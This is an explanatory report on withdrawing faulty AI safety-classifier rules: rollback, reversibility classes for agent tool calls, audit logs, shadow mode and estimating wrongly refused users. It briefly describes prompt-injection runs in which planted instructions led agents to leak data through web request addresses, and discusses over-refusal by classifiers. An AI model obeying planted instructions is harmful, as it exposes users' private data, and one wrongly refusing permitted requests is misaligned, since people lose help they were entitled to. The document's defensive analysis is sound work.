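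Rollback caught all three damaged versions in each of three series and none in the fourth, an average of 2.2 of 3 per series. The measured drops in the fourth series were 6.0, 9.5 and 13.4%, all within the 15% that the method allowed. Even when rollback worked, the damaged version had already been in use. Qin and colleagues conclude that a system should have a release check first, with rollback as a backup.

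That order makes sense for assistants too, but the catch rates do not apply to them. Random noise harms a robot's performance in general, and the release check measured the same score that the noise lowered. OpenAI's checks did not measure the fault in GPT-4o. A faulty classification rule may also affect only one subject. If biology questions make up 1% of an assistant's traffic and a new rule blocks all of them, the overall rate of successful answers falls by about one percentage point. An alarm set at 15% would not go off, so the operator has to monitor each category separately.

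Operators can test a classifier on thousands of stored requests, rather than the 30 trials used in the robot experiment. The larger sample should reduce the number of good versions rejected by chance. This matters most when the new version is a correction, because the old fault remains for as long as the check delays its release.

In the same study, a safety filter for the robots' actions removed 98 to 100% of rule violations on five of six tasks, but mostly by cancelling whole actions, and the robots completed no tasks while it was on. The researchers had measured violations but not task completion. Similarly, an assistant that refused every question would pass any release check that counted only dangerous answers.

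### What a rollback leaves undone

Restoring the old GPT-4o changed later answers but could not undo decisions people had already made on the faulty version's advice. Someone who resigned because the chatbot praised an impulsive plan would still be without a job. The operator can tell that person the advice was faulty if it knows who received it.

An assistant can cause different kinds of damage when it acts through tools. If it sends a confidential file to the wrong customer, the customer will still remember what they read even if the message is deleted. Deleted data can be restored if a backup exists, but a backup made at midnight lacks everything added since.

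Wrongful refusals are easy to overlook because they leave no action to reverse. If a faulty biology rule blocks a parent's question about a cleaning product their child has swallowed, correcting the rule the next day is too late to help that family. A late answer may still help a student with a long project, so an operator correcting past refusals has to check whether each person still needs the answer.

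### Five classes of reversibility

An operator can limit this damage by deciding in advance which actions an assistant may take on its own. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes by how fully someone could undo them. The examples are tools the paper tested. Git, which appears twice, is a program that records the history of a project's files.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
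|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Reading from a database | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Saving a change to a Git project's history | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Creating a database table, which can leave a trace after deletion | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
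| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the changes prepared for Git's next save | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Overwriting a database entry with no saved copy | Never act alone |

Sending content to outsiders also falls under R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. The 450-dollar refund from earlier sections would probably be R3, because the operator would need the customer or the bank to return the money. Refusing a question changes nothing outside the conversation and would presumably be R0, so the classes do not account for help that arrives too late.

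An action is R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an audit log can meet the first condition but not the other two. For example, an agent can't unsend an e-mail even if the log records it perfectly.

The labels are uncertain. The project has classified 536 tools, 62% as R0 and 21% as R4, but these labels are drafts made with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI help, 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo. An operator that relied on the draft labels could let an assistant act alone too often.

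### What the classes caught in recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi replayed the tool calls from 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see where different approval rules would have paused the runs. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in something the agent read. The other 1,209 were ordinary tasks, such as helping airline or shop customers.

The main rule used the five classes and tracked what the agent had read. Once the agent had read data, the rule treated any later call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination was on an approved list. The comparison was a simpler rule that required confirmation before anything was written.

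The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of them to a particular action. The main rule would have paused all 29 actions, while the simpler rule would have paused 18. On the ordinary tasks, the main rule would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

The main rule's whole advantage came from how it treated web requests. An agent can leak private data by putting it in the address of a page it requests, so the main rule treated such requests as possible leaks. When the researchers counted them as ordinary reading, the main rule also caught only 18. The replay is therefore stronger evidence for watching web requests than for the five classes themselves.

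The approvals would also burden users. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a pause, and people who face so many requests may start approving them without reading them. Saving a copy before a change, so that the change counts as R1, removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests. The replay couldn't show what users would have decided at each pause or what the agents would have done next.

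### How undoing a change can destroy later work

Even a restorable change can be risky to undo if someone has worked on the same data since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a second edit on behalf of a colleague, and then tried to undo the agent's edit in three ways:

- Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight tests.
- Restoring the copy only if nobody had touched the file since left the colleague's work intact in all eight, but also left the agent's mistake in place.
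- Merging the versions removed the mistake and kept the colleague's work in the four tests where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the four where both had changed the same line, the software left the file for a person to sort out.

In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had later added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the starting state would have passed.

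Operators face the same problem when they correct decisions in bulk. Suppose a faulty rule lets an assistant change 300 customers' delivery addresses on Monday, and one customer moves house and enters a new address on Tuesday. Restoring Monday's backup on Wednesday would send that customer's parcels to the old house. A safer method is to save the old value with each change and restore it only where the faulty value is still there. This method worked in the study's database tests, and it preserved the newer value where the same entry had changed again.

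### When the old version causes new problems

Restoring an earlier version of a rule can be unsafe, because the operator usually had a reason to replace it. For example, Anthropic added a classifier after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. Withdrawing it would have spared programmers some false positives but reopened the bypass, which by then was known outside the company. Operators should therefore record why they replaced each version, so that an engineer in a hurry does not reintroduce a vulnerability that had been fixed.

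An old version may also no longer work with the other components. A threshold of 0.7 might suit the classifier it was set for, but if a retrained classifier gives lower scores to the same requests, restoring that threshold would let dangerous ones through. Qin and colleagues make a similar point about robots, whose surroundings may have changed since the old version learned to work in them. The operator can avoid a mismatch by restoring a classifier, threshold and written policy that it has already tested together.

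A rollback can also leave the system's internal records out of date. In the robot experiment, the software did not rebuild each module's history of its best results after a rollback, so it could keep comparing new versions with one no longer in use. An assistant's monitoring could fail in the same way if its baseline refusal rate still came from the withdrawn rule.

Sometimes the old version is no longer available, for instance because the supplier of a rented model has retired it. If no earlier version is both available and safe, the operator may have to switch off the affected function and refuse everyone who needs it until a corrected rule is ready.

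## How a faulty classification rule is withdrawn and its decisions reviewed

The kind of policy artifact that holds a faulty rule affects how quickly an operator can withdraw it and write a better one. Decisions already made under the rule need a separate review.

### Rules in code, written policies and trained weights

Open Policy Agent (OPA) loads its rules in bundles, which its *Bundles* documentation describes as compressed archives of rule files and data. A bundle can include a manifest that gives the revision, for instance as a Git commit identifier. Each running copy of OPA checks a server for a new bundle at intervals, every 10 to 20 seconds in the documentation's example, and applies it without a restart. To withdraw a rule, the operator puts the old files back on the server.

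Two of OPA's safety features can keep a faulty rule in force. If a new bundle's signature does not verify, OPA keeps using its current bundle and reports the failure. This protects against tampering, but if an engineer signs the replacement with the wrong key, the faulty rules stay active. OPA can also save its current bundle to disk so that it can start when the bundle server is unreachable. An OPA instance that missed the rollback and then restarted during an outage would load the faulty rules again.

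A written policy works differently, because a model reads it every time it classifies something. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that take a policy and the content to classify, then return a verdict with their reasoning. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens with instructions, definitions, criteria and borderline examples. Editing the policy changes the rule at once, and restoring the old text withdraws the new rule.

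The operator's version number should cover the whole prompt, the model and its settings, because a newer model, or a different setting for how long the model reasons, can change the verdict even when the policy text stays the same. OpenAI also found that adding policies to the same prompt makes the model slightly less accurate, so adding a fraud policy could change verdicts under an unchanged biology policy.

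A traditional classifier learns a policy only from thousands of examples that people have labeled according to it. Changing the policy means retraining the classifier, which takes time and money. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and they are faster and cheaper to run. They can also be quick to withdraw, because the operator only has to load the old weights and threshold.

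| | Rules in code | Written policy | Trained weights with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one version must include | All rule files and data | The whole prompt, the model and its settings | The weights and the threshold |
| How to withdraw it | Publish the old bundle | Restore the old prompt, model and settings | Load the old weights and threshold |
| How to correct it | Edit the code | Edit the text | Retrain, or move the threshold |
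| What comparing the files of two versions shows | Which rules changed | Which words changed, but not how the model will apply them | Almost nothing |

OpenAI combines the last two kinds. In areas such as biology, small classifiers flag content that may be relevant, and a reasoning model then applies the written policy to it. Receipts for such a system need to record the version of each stage. If the small classifiers miss a request, it never reaches the reasoning model, so correcting the policy text would not help.

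### Recording who approved a rule and why

A reviewer who finds a faulty rule will want to know what its approvers knew at the time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording approvals in the same hash-chained log as technical events. Each approval entry records who decided, why, what the approval covers, any conditions, and the supporting documents. Waivers, which permit a departure from a standard control for a limited time or purpose, have their own entry type. An operator could require a logged approval before any high-risk release.

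With such an entry, a later reviewer of the GPT-4o update could have seen why OpenAI set its testers' doubts aside.

The proposal's core fields identify the model, the dataset and the deployment, but not the policy. An operator would need to add the policy version so that a reviewer could match an approval to the decisions made under it. Ojewale and colleagues have built a small working version but have not studied how auditors use it. They also caution that the log shows the order of events, not their causes. A rise in complaints after a release is reason to suspect the new rule, but does not prove it is at fault.

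PayPal's AI gateway implements some of these controls in software. Its rules determine which staff may use which models and how much they may spend, but a classification rule could go through the same steps. When a business unit's request for a new spending limit needs approval, nobody can approve their own request, and a rejection must include a comment. Sasidharan and colleagues write that the reviewer can tie an approval to the exact edits reviewed, which exposes any later change to the proposal. The software saves each policy change and its log entry in a single database transaction, so neither is saved without the other.

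### Shadow mode and the comparison of decisions

Shadow mode shows an operator how a new rule would treat real requests before it affects anyone. PayPal's gateway always tracks usage and has a separate switch for enforcement. A new monthly limit also counts money that people have already spent that month, so enforcing it immediately could block some of them.

An operator can also try the rule on stored requests. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a policy decision point that allows an action, denies it or sends it to a person for review. Before releasing a new policy version, the operator runs a fixed set of cases through it and lists the cases it newly allows, denies or sends for review. The list is especially useful when the rule consists of trained weights, because an engineer can learn little from comparing the old and new weights.

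The comparison shows where two versions disagree, but not which one is right. VeriWeave wrongly allowed none of the 60,000 synthetic cases in its main test. In a separate test of 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulations, two people independently labelled every case the same way. The rule-based systems were more cautious than these people, and a language model, Gemma 4 31B, came closer to their answers. Two versions of a rule could therefore agree on every case and both refuse too much, so someone has to read a sample of the cases to check.

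Shadow mode also cannot show how users will react to a refusal. A user whose question is refused may reword it or leave. In shadow mode, the same user gets an answer and continues, so the rule is applied to later messages the user might never have written after a refusal.

### Staged release and withdrawal

After shadow mode, an operator can put the rule in force for a small group. PayPal calls this a pilot and gives it an end date, named groups and its own enforcement switch. Two versions are then in force at once, so a reviewer can't tell from the time of a decision which one applied. Ojewale and colleagues would log the scope of each stage so that the reviewer could tell whether a disputed decision fell within the pilot.

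A withdrawal is complete only when every server has stopped using the faulty version. PayPal's management software therefore shows both the saved revision and the enforced revision, which is the one in force. When an administrator withdraws a faulty rule, the saved revision changes immediately, but each server keeps applying the rule until it next fetches an update.

If a server cannot load the update, it keeps the last revision that loaded correctly, which may contain the faulty rule. A reviewer who looked only at decisions made before the update was issued would miss any that this server made under the faulty rule afterwards. Searching by policy version would find them.

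### Why the old rule needs a new number

Suppose version 12 of a rule is faulty and the operator wants version 11 back. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, argues that the operator should republish version 11's content as version 13. This is part of AAM/5C, a proposed design for company software in which agents can act only with a permission issued under the current policy. Each permission carries the policy's epoch, a number that only increases, and enforcement points reject any permission whose epoch is below a set minimum.

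To cancel the permissions that agents obtained under version 12, the operator raises the minimum version to 13. It then restores version 11 under a new number, because the enforcement points would reject every permission issued under the old one. Lowering the minimum to 11 would make them accept those permissions, but it would also make the cancelled version 12 permissions valid again.

Reviewers can also use the new number to distinguish receipts issued before the incident, which are marked 11, from those issued after it, which are marked 13. The policy digest alone might not separate them, since both versions have the same content.

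A signed policy bundle can include the time of signing, but Open Policy Agent (OPA) ignores it when checking the signature, so it will accept an old bundle again. This makes rollback simple, but someone who took over the bundle server could also bring back an old, properly signed rule with a known weakness.

### Agents that still follow the withdrawn rule

An agent that reads the policy at the start of a long task may still be working from that copy hours later. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of two, four or eight agents. It reversed the policy in every run, from deny to allow or from allow to deny, and compared three ways of handling the change.

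| How the agents handled the policy | Runs with an action that broke the current policy | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Used the old copy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Reread the current policy | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Reread it, then passed a version check | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

The policy always changed to its opposite, so an old copy was always wrong. The results therefore show the damage an outdated policy can do, not how often agents have one. The version check stopped the one remaining wrong action, but it also blocked 37 authorised actions.

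In a separate test, a check rejected plans that agents had made under the old policy. Some agents then got one chance to make a new plan, with a message explaining the mismatch. They completed none of their 120 authorised actions, while agents that read the current policy before planning completed all 120. After a rollback, restarting a half-finished task may therefore be safer than asking the agent to repair its plan.

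Goujon would also have an enforcement point refuse an action if its list of cancelled permissions is older than a fixed limit. A shorter limit stops the withdrawn rule sooner, but makes a brief network fault more likely to block legitimate work.

### Finding the people whom version 12 refused

In an invented example, version 12 of a biology classifier runs for 30 hours at 200,000 requests an hour, and the assistant refuses every request that the classifier flags. The classifier flags 30,000 of the 6,000,000 requests. The operator has kept all the requests, so it can find the affected decisions by replaying the requests under version 11, which flags 12,000.

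| | Version 11 flags | Version 11 permits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 12 flagged | 11,000 | 19,000 | 30,000 |
| Version 12 permitted | 1,000 | 5,969,000 | 5,970,000 |
| Total | 12,000 | 5,988,000 | 6,000,000 |

Version 12 added 19,000 refusals and removed 1,000, but the totals show only the net increase of 18,000. Users affected by the added refusals may have been wrongly refused, and users whose requests were no longer refused may have received dangerous answers.

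Version 11 is not necessarily right about the 19,000, so reviewers read a random 400 of them and judge that 380 of the refusals were wrong. That is 95%, which gives an estimate of 18,050 wrong refusals. The 95% interval is

$$19{,}000 \times \left(0.95 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{400}}\right),$$

or roughly 17,600 to 18,500. The interval covers only the chance involved in picking the sample. If the reviewers misunderstand the policy, the true number could lie well outside it.

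The sample gives a good estimate of the number but does not identify the other people. To identify them, reviewers would have to read the remaining 18,600 requests, which would take 310 hours at one minute each. The operator could instead tell all 19,000 users that they may ask again. Under the restored rule they would all get answers, including the roughly 950 whom version 12 was right to refuse. The operator has to decide whether to accept that risk, which may well be too high for a biology classifier.

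Until a corrected version was ready, the restored rule would let through about 32 requests an hour like those 950. The operator should keep the 950 cases as training examples for the corrected version.

The comparison does not detect mistakes that both versions make. Some of the 11,000 requests that both flagged may be harmless, and some of the 5,969,000 that both permitted may be dangerous. If the operator adds some of the 11,000 to the reviewers' sample, it can estimate how many of the 11,000 were wrongly refused. The reviewers could also no longer assume that every case was a suspected mistake.

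### Finding the requests that version 12 let through

The operator can find the 19,000 by replaying only the 30,000 requests that version 12 flagged. The 1,000 are among the 5,970,000 requests that version 12 permitted, about one in every 6,000. An operator that kept receipts and content only for refusals could not find any of them. If it had also kept a random 1% of permitted requests, it would expect to find about 10.

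Recorded scores would be enough only if the threshold were the sole difference between the two versions. Lowering a threshold can only add flags, and raising it can only remove them. Version 12 added some flags and removed others, so something else must have changed too, probably the weights. The operator therefore needs the text of the permitted requests to run version 11 on them.

Chance differences between runs could also hide the 1,000. If 0.02% of verdicts changed by chance, replaying 6,000,000 requests would produce 1,200 differences even with a sound rule, so one replay is not enough.

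A cheaper method is to keep version 11 running in shadow mode after the release and store its verdict in every receipt. The operator could then find both groups with a search, even if it had erased the content. It would also have had an early warning, because version 12 flagged an average of 1,000 requests an hour when version 11 would have flagged 400. The drawback is that the operator must pay to run two classifiers on every request, perhaps for the first few weeks after each release.

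Suppose instead that the operator has no shadow verdicts and discovers the fault after erasing everything except the receipts and a random sample of 300 flagged requests. It can still list the 30,000 people whom version 12 refused, but it cannot separate the 19,000 from the 11,000. If replay and review show that 180 of the 300 were wrong refusals that version 11 would have avoided, the operator can estimate that there were 18,000 such refusals in total, with an interval of about 16,300 to 19,700. It could give a regulator that estimate, but it would have to contact all 30,000 people to be sure of reaching everyone it had wrongly refused.

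### Adding corrections to the log

When a reviewer finds that a refusal was wrong, the operator should add a correction to the log and leave the original entry unchanged. Overwriting the entry would break the hash chain. It would also make the log false, because the assistant did refuse the request, and the user may have acted on that refusal.

For one user in the example, the relevant entries might look like this:

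| Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 05:40 | Approval | Two named people approve version 12 and give their reasons |
| Monday 06:00 | Release | Version 12 is in force on all servers |
| Monday 14:20 | Decision | The assistant refuses request R-881 under version 12 |
| Tuesday 11:10 | Incident | An engineer links a rise in complaints to version 12 |
| Tuesday 12:00 | Rollback | Version 13, with the content of version 11, is in force on all servers |
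| Thursday 09:30 | Correction | A reviewer finds the refusal of R-881 wrong, and the operator invites the user to ask again |

The correction should point to the original receipt and record the reviewer, the policy they applied and what the operator did for the user. If the reviewer was mistaken, a second correction can point to the first. To find unfinished cases, the operator searches the affected set for version 12 decisions that have no correction yet.

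Ojewale and colleagues propose that the entries for an incident record when someone detected the problem, who assessed it, what evidence they used, what they decided and what remained to be done. Their event types include approvals, releases and incidents, but not the correction of a single decision, so an operator would have to add one for that.

A reviewer should also ask separately whether the assistant applied version 12 correctly to R-881 and whether the user should have received an answer, given what the policy was meant to allow. In the example, the assistant applied version 12 correctly but still treated the user wrongly. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues keep each old decision tied to the policy in force at the time, so that a later change does not make a correctly applied old rule look like a software error.

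### Whether tightening a rule needs approval

Goujon would require two operators to sign before loosening a rule, but would let either of them tighten it alone and tell the others afterwards, because a default refusal "creates no new security risk". Similarly, PayPal lets a business unit's administrator switch off a model for that unit without approval.

The argument is strong in an emergency. If an assistant is giving out dangerous instructions at night, nobody should have to wait for a second signature before stopping it.

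But a refusal that creates no security risk can still do harm, as with the parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product. In the example, version 12 wrongly refused about 600 people an hour. One person could introduce this kind of mistake in minutes, but withdrawing the version would count as loosening, so Goujon's rule would require two signatures. If one of the two people could not be reached for eight hours, the assistant would wrongly refuse another 4,800 people.

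Goujon sets a limit on wrongful refusals, normally 0.5% of legitimate actions. Version 12 flagged only 0.5% of all requests, so it would have reached that limit only if almost every flag was wrong. The limit for real-time healthcare is 0.05%, which version 12 would have exceeded. These limits are design targets, and Goujon's book reports no measurements.

Goujon also limits the exemption to changes in controls that the approved policy already contains, such as lowering a spending limit. A retrained classifier would not qualify, and it shouldn't, because retraining can remove refusals as well as add them. Version 12 refused far more requests overall than version 11, but it permitted 1,000 that version 11 would have refused. Rewriting a policy that a model reads can have the same mixed effect. Lowering a classifier's threshold would qualify, because it can only add refusals.

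A reasonable compromise would let one person lower a threshold immediately, but have the change expire after a few hours unless a second person confirms it. The people who approve a new version could approve a return to the previous version at the same time, unless the previous version has a known weakness. One engineer could then withdraw a faulty rule at night without weakening the assistant in a way nobody had agreed to.

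### One wrong entry in Meta's image bank, 2022

A case involving image matching on a social network, not an AI assistant, shows the harm that making a rule stricter even once without review can do. Meta keeps banks of images that human reviewers have judged to break its rules, and its software automatically removes matching posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts, examined an error in one of these banks in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Meta had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, and the Board found that this one entry had caused a "mass and disproportionate removal" of the image.

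Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won. Each successful appeal corrected the decision on one post but left the cartoon in the bank, so the software could go on removing it from other people's posts. Meta took the cartoon out of the bank only after the case reached the Oversight Board. According to the Board, Meta then also restored other posts that the software had wrongly removed because of the bank.

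Meta needed to link each appeal to the bank entry that had caused the removal, and to have someone review any entry whose removals were repeatedly overturned. An operator can do the same for an assistant by counting successful complaints for each policy version. If enough users had complained, these counts would have shown a problem with version 12 within hours.

Meta has since reported, in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, that teams without a way to flag banked content for another review were building one. The company was also in the early stages of testing a "hygiene sweep", which uses appeals to find patterns in the causes of wrongful removals. The Board had also asked for a limit on the time between flagging an entry for review and removing it from the bank. Meta's response gives no figures on whether wrong entries now leave the banks sooner.

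Users in the EU now also get a statement of reasons under the Digital Services Act. The statement does not have to identify the bank entry, so a user whose cartoon was removed still might not learn that the same entry had led to the removal of hundreds of other copies.
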